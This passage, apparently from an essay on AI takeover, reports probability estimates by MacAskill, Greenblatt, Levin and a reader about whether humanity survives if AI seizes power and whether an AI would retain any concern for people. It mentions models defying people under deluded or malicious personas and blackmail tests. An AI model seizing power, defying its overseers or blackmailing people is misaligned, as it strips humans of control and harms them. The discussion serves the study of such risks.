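MacAskill is more hopeful. If humanity loses power to AI, he puts the chance that the species survives beyond 2100 at 80% or more, close to Greenblatt's 75%. He also expects people to feel fairly content with most such outcomes.

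Levin suspects that all these calculations assume an AI that is too rational. He says that when current models defy people, they have usually taken on a deluded or malicious persona, and that an AI in that state wouldn't work out how many galaxies it would lose by keeping people alive. The blackmail tests are consistent with this, if the model really was playing a character from a story.

The reader who proposed the calculation with stars also thinks that a takeover would be evidence that the AI's training went badly. Training an AI to care about people in a way that survives superintelligence would, in this reader's view, require so much to go right that there would be no takeover. This reader put the chance of even slight concern, from any source including trade, at no more than 10–15%. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with that range, while keeping his 20% chance that a small motive fails, leaves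 only about a one in ten chance that concern for people would save them from the AI's industry.
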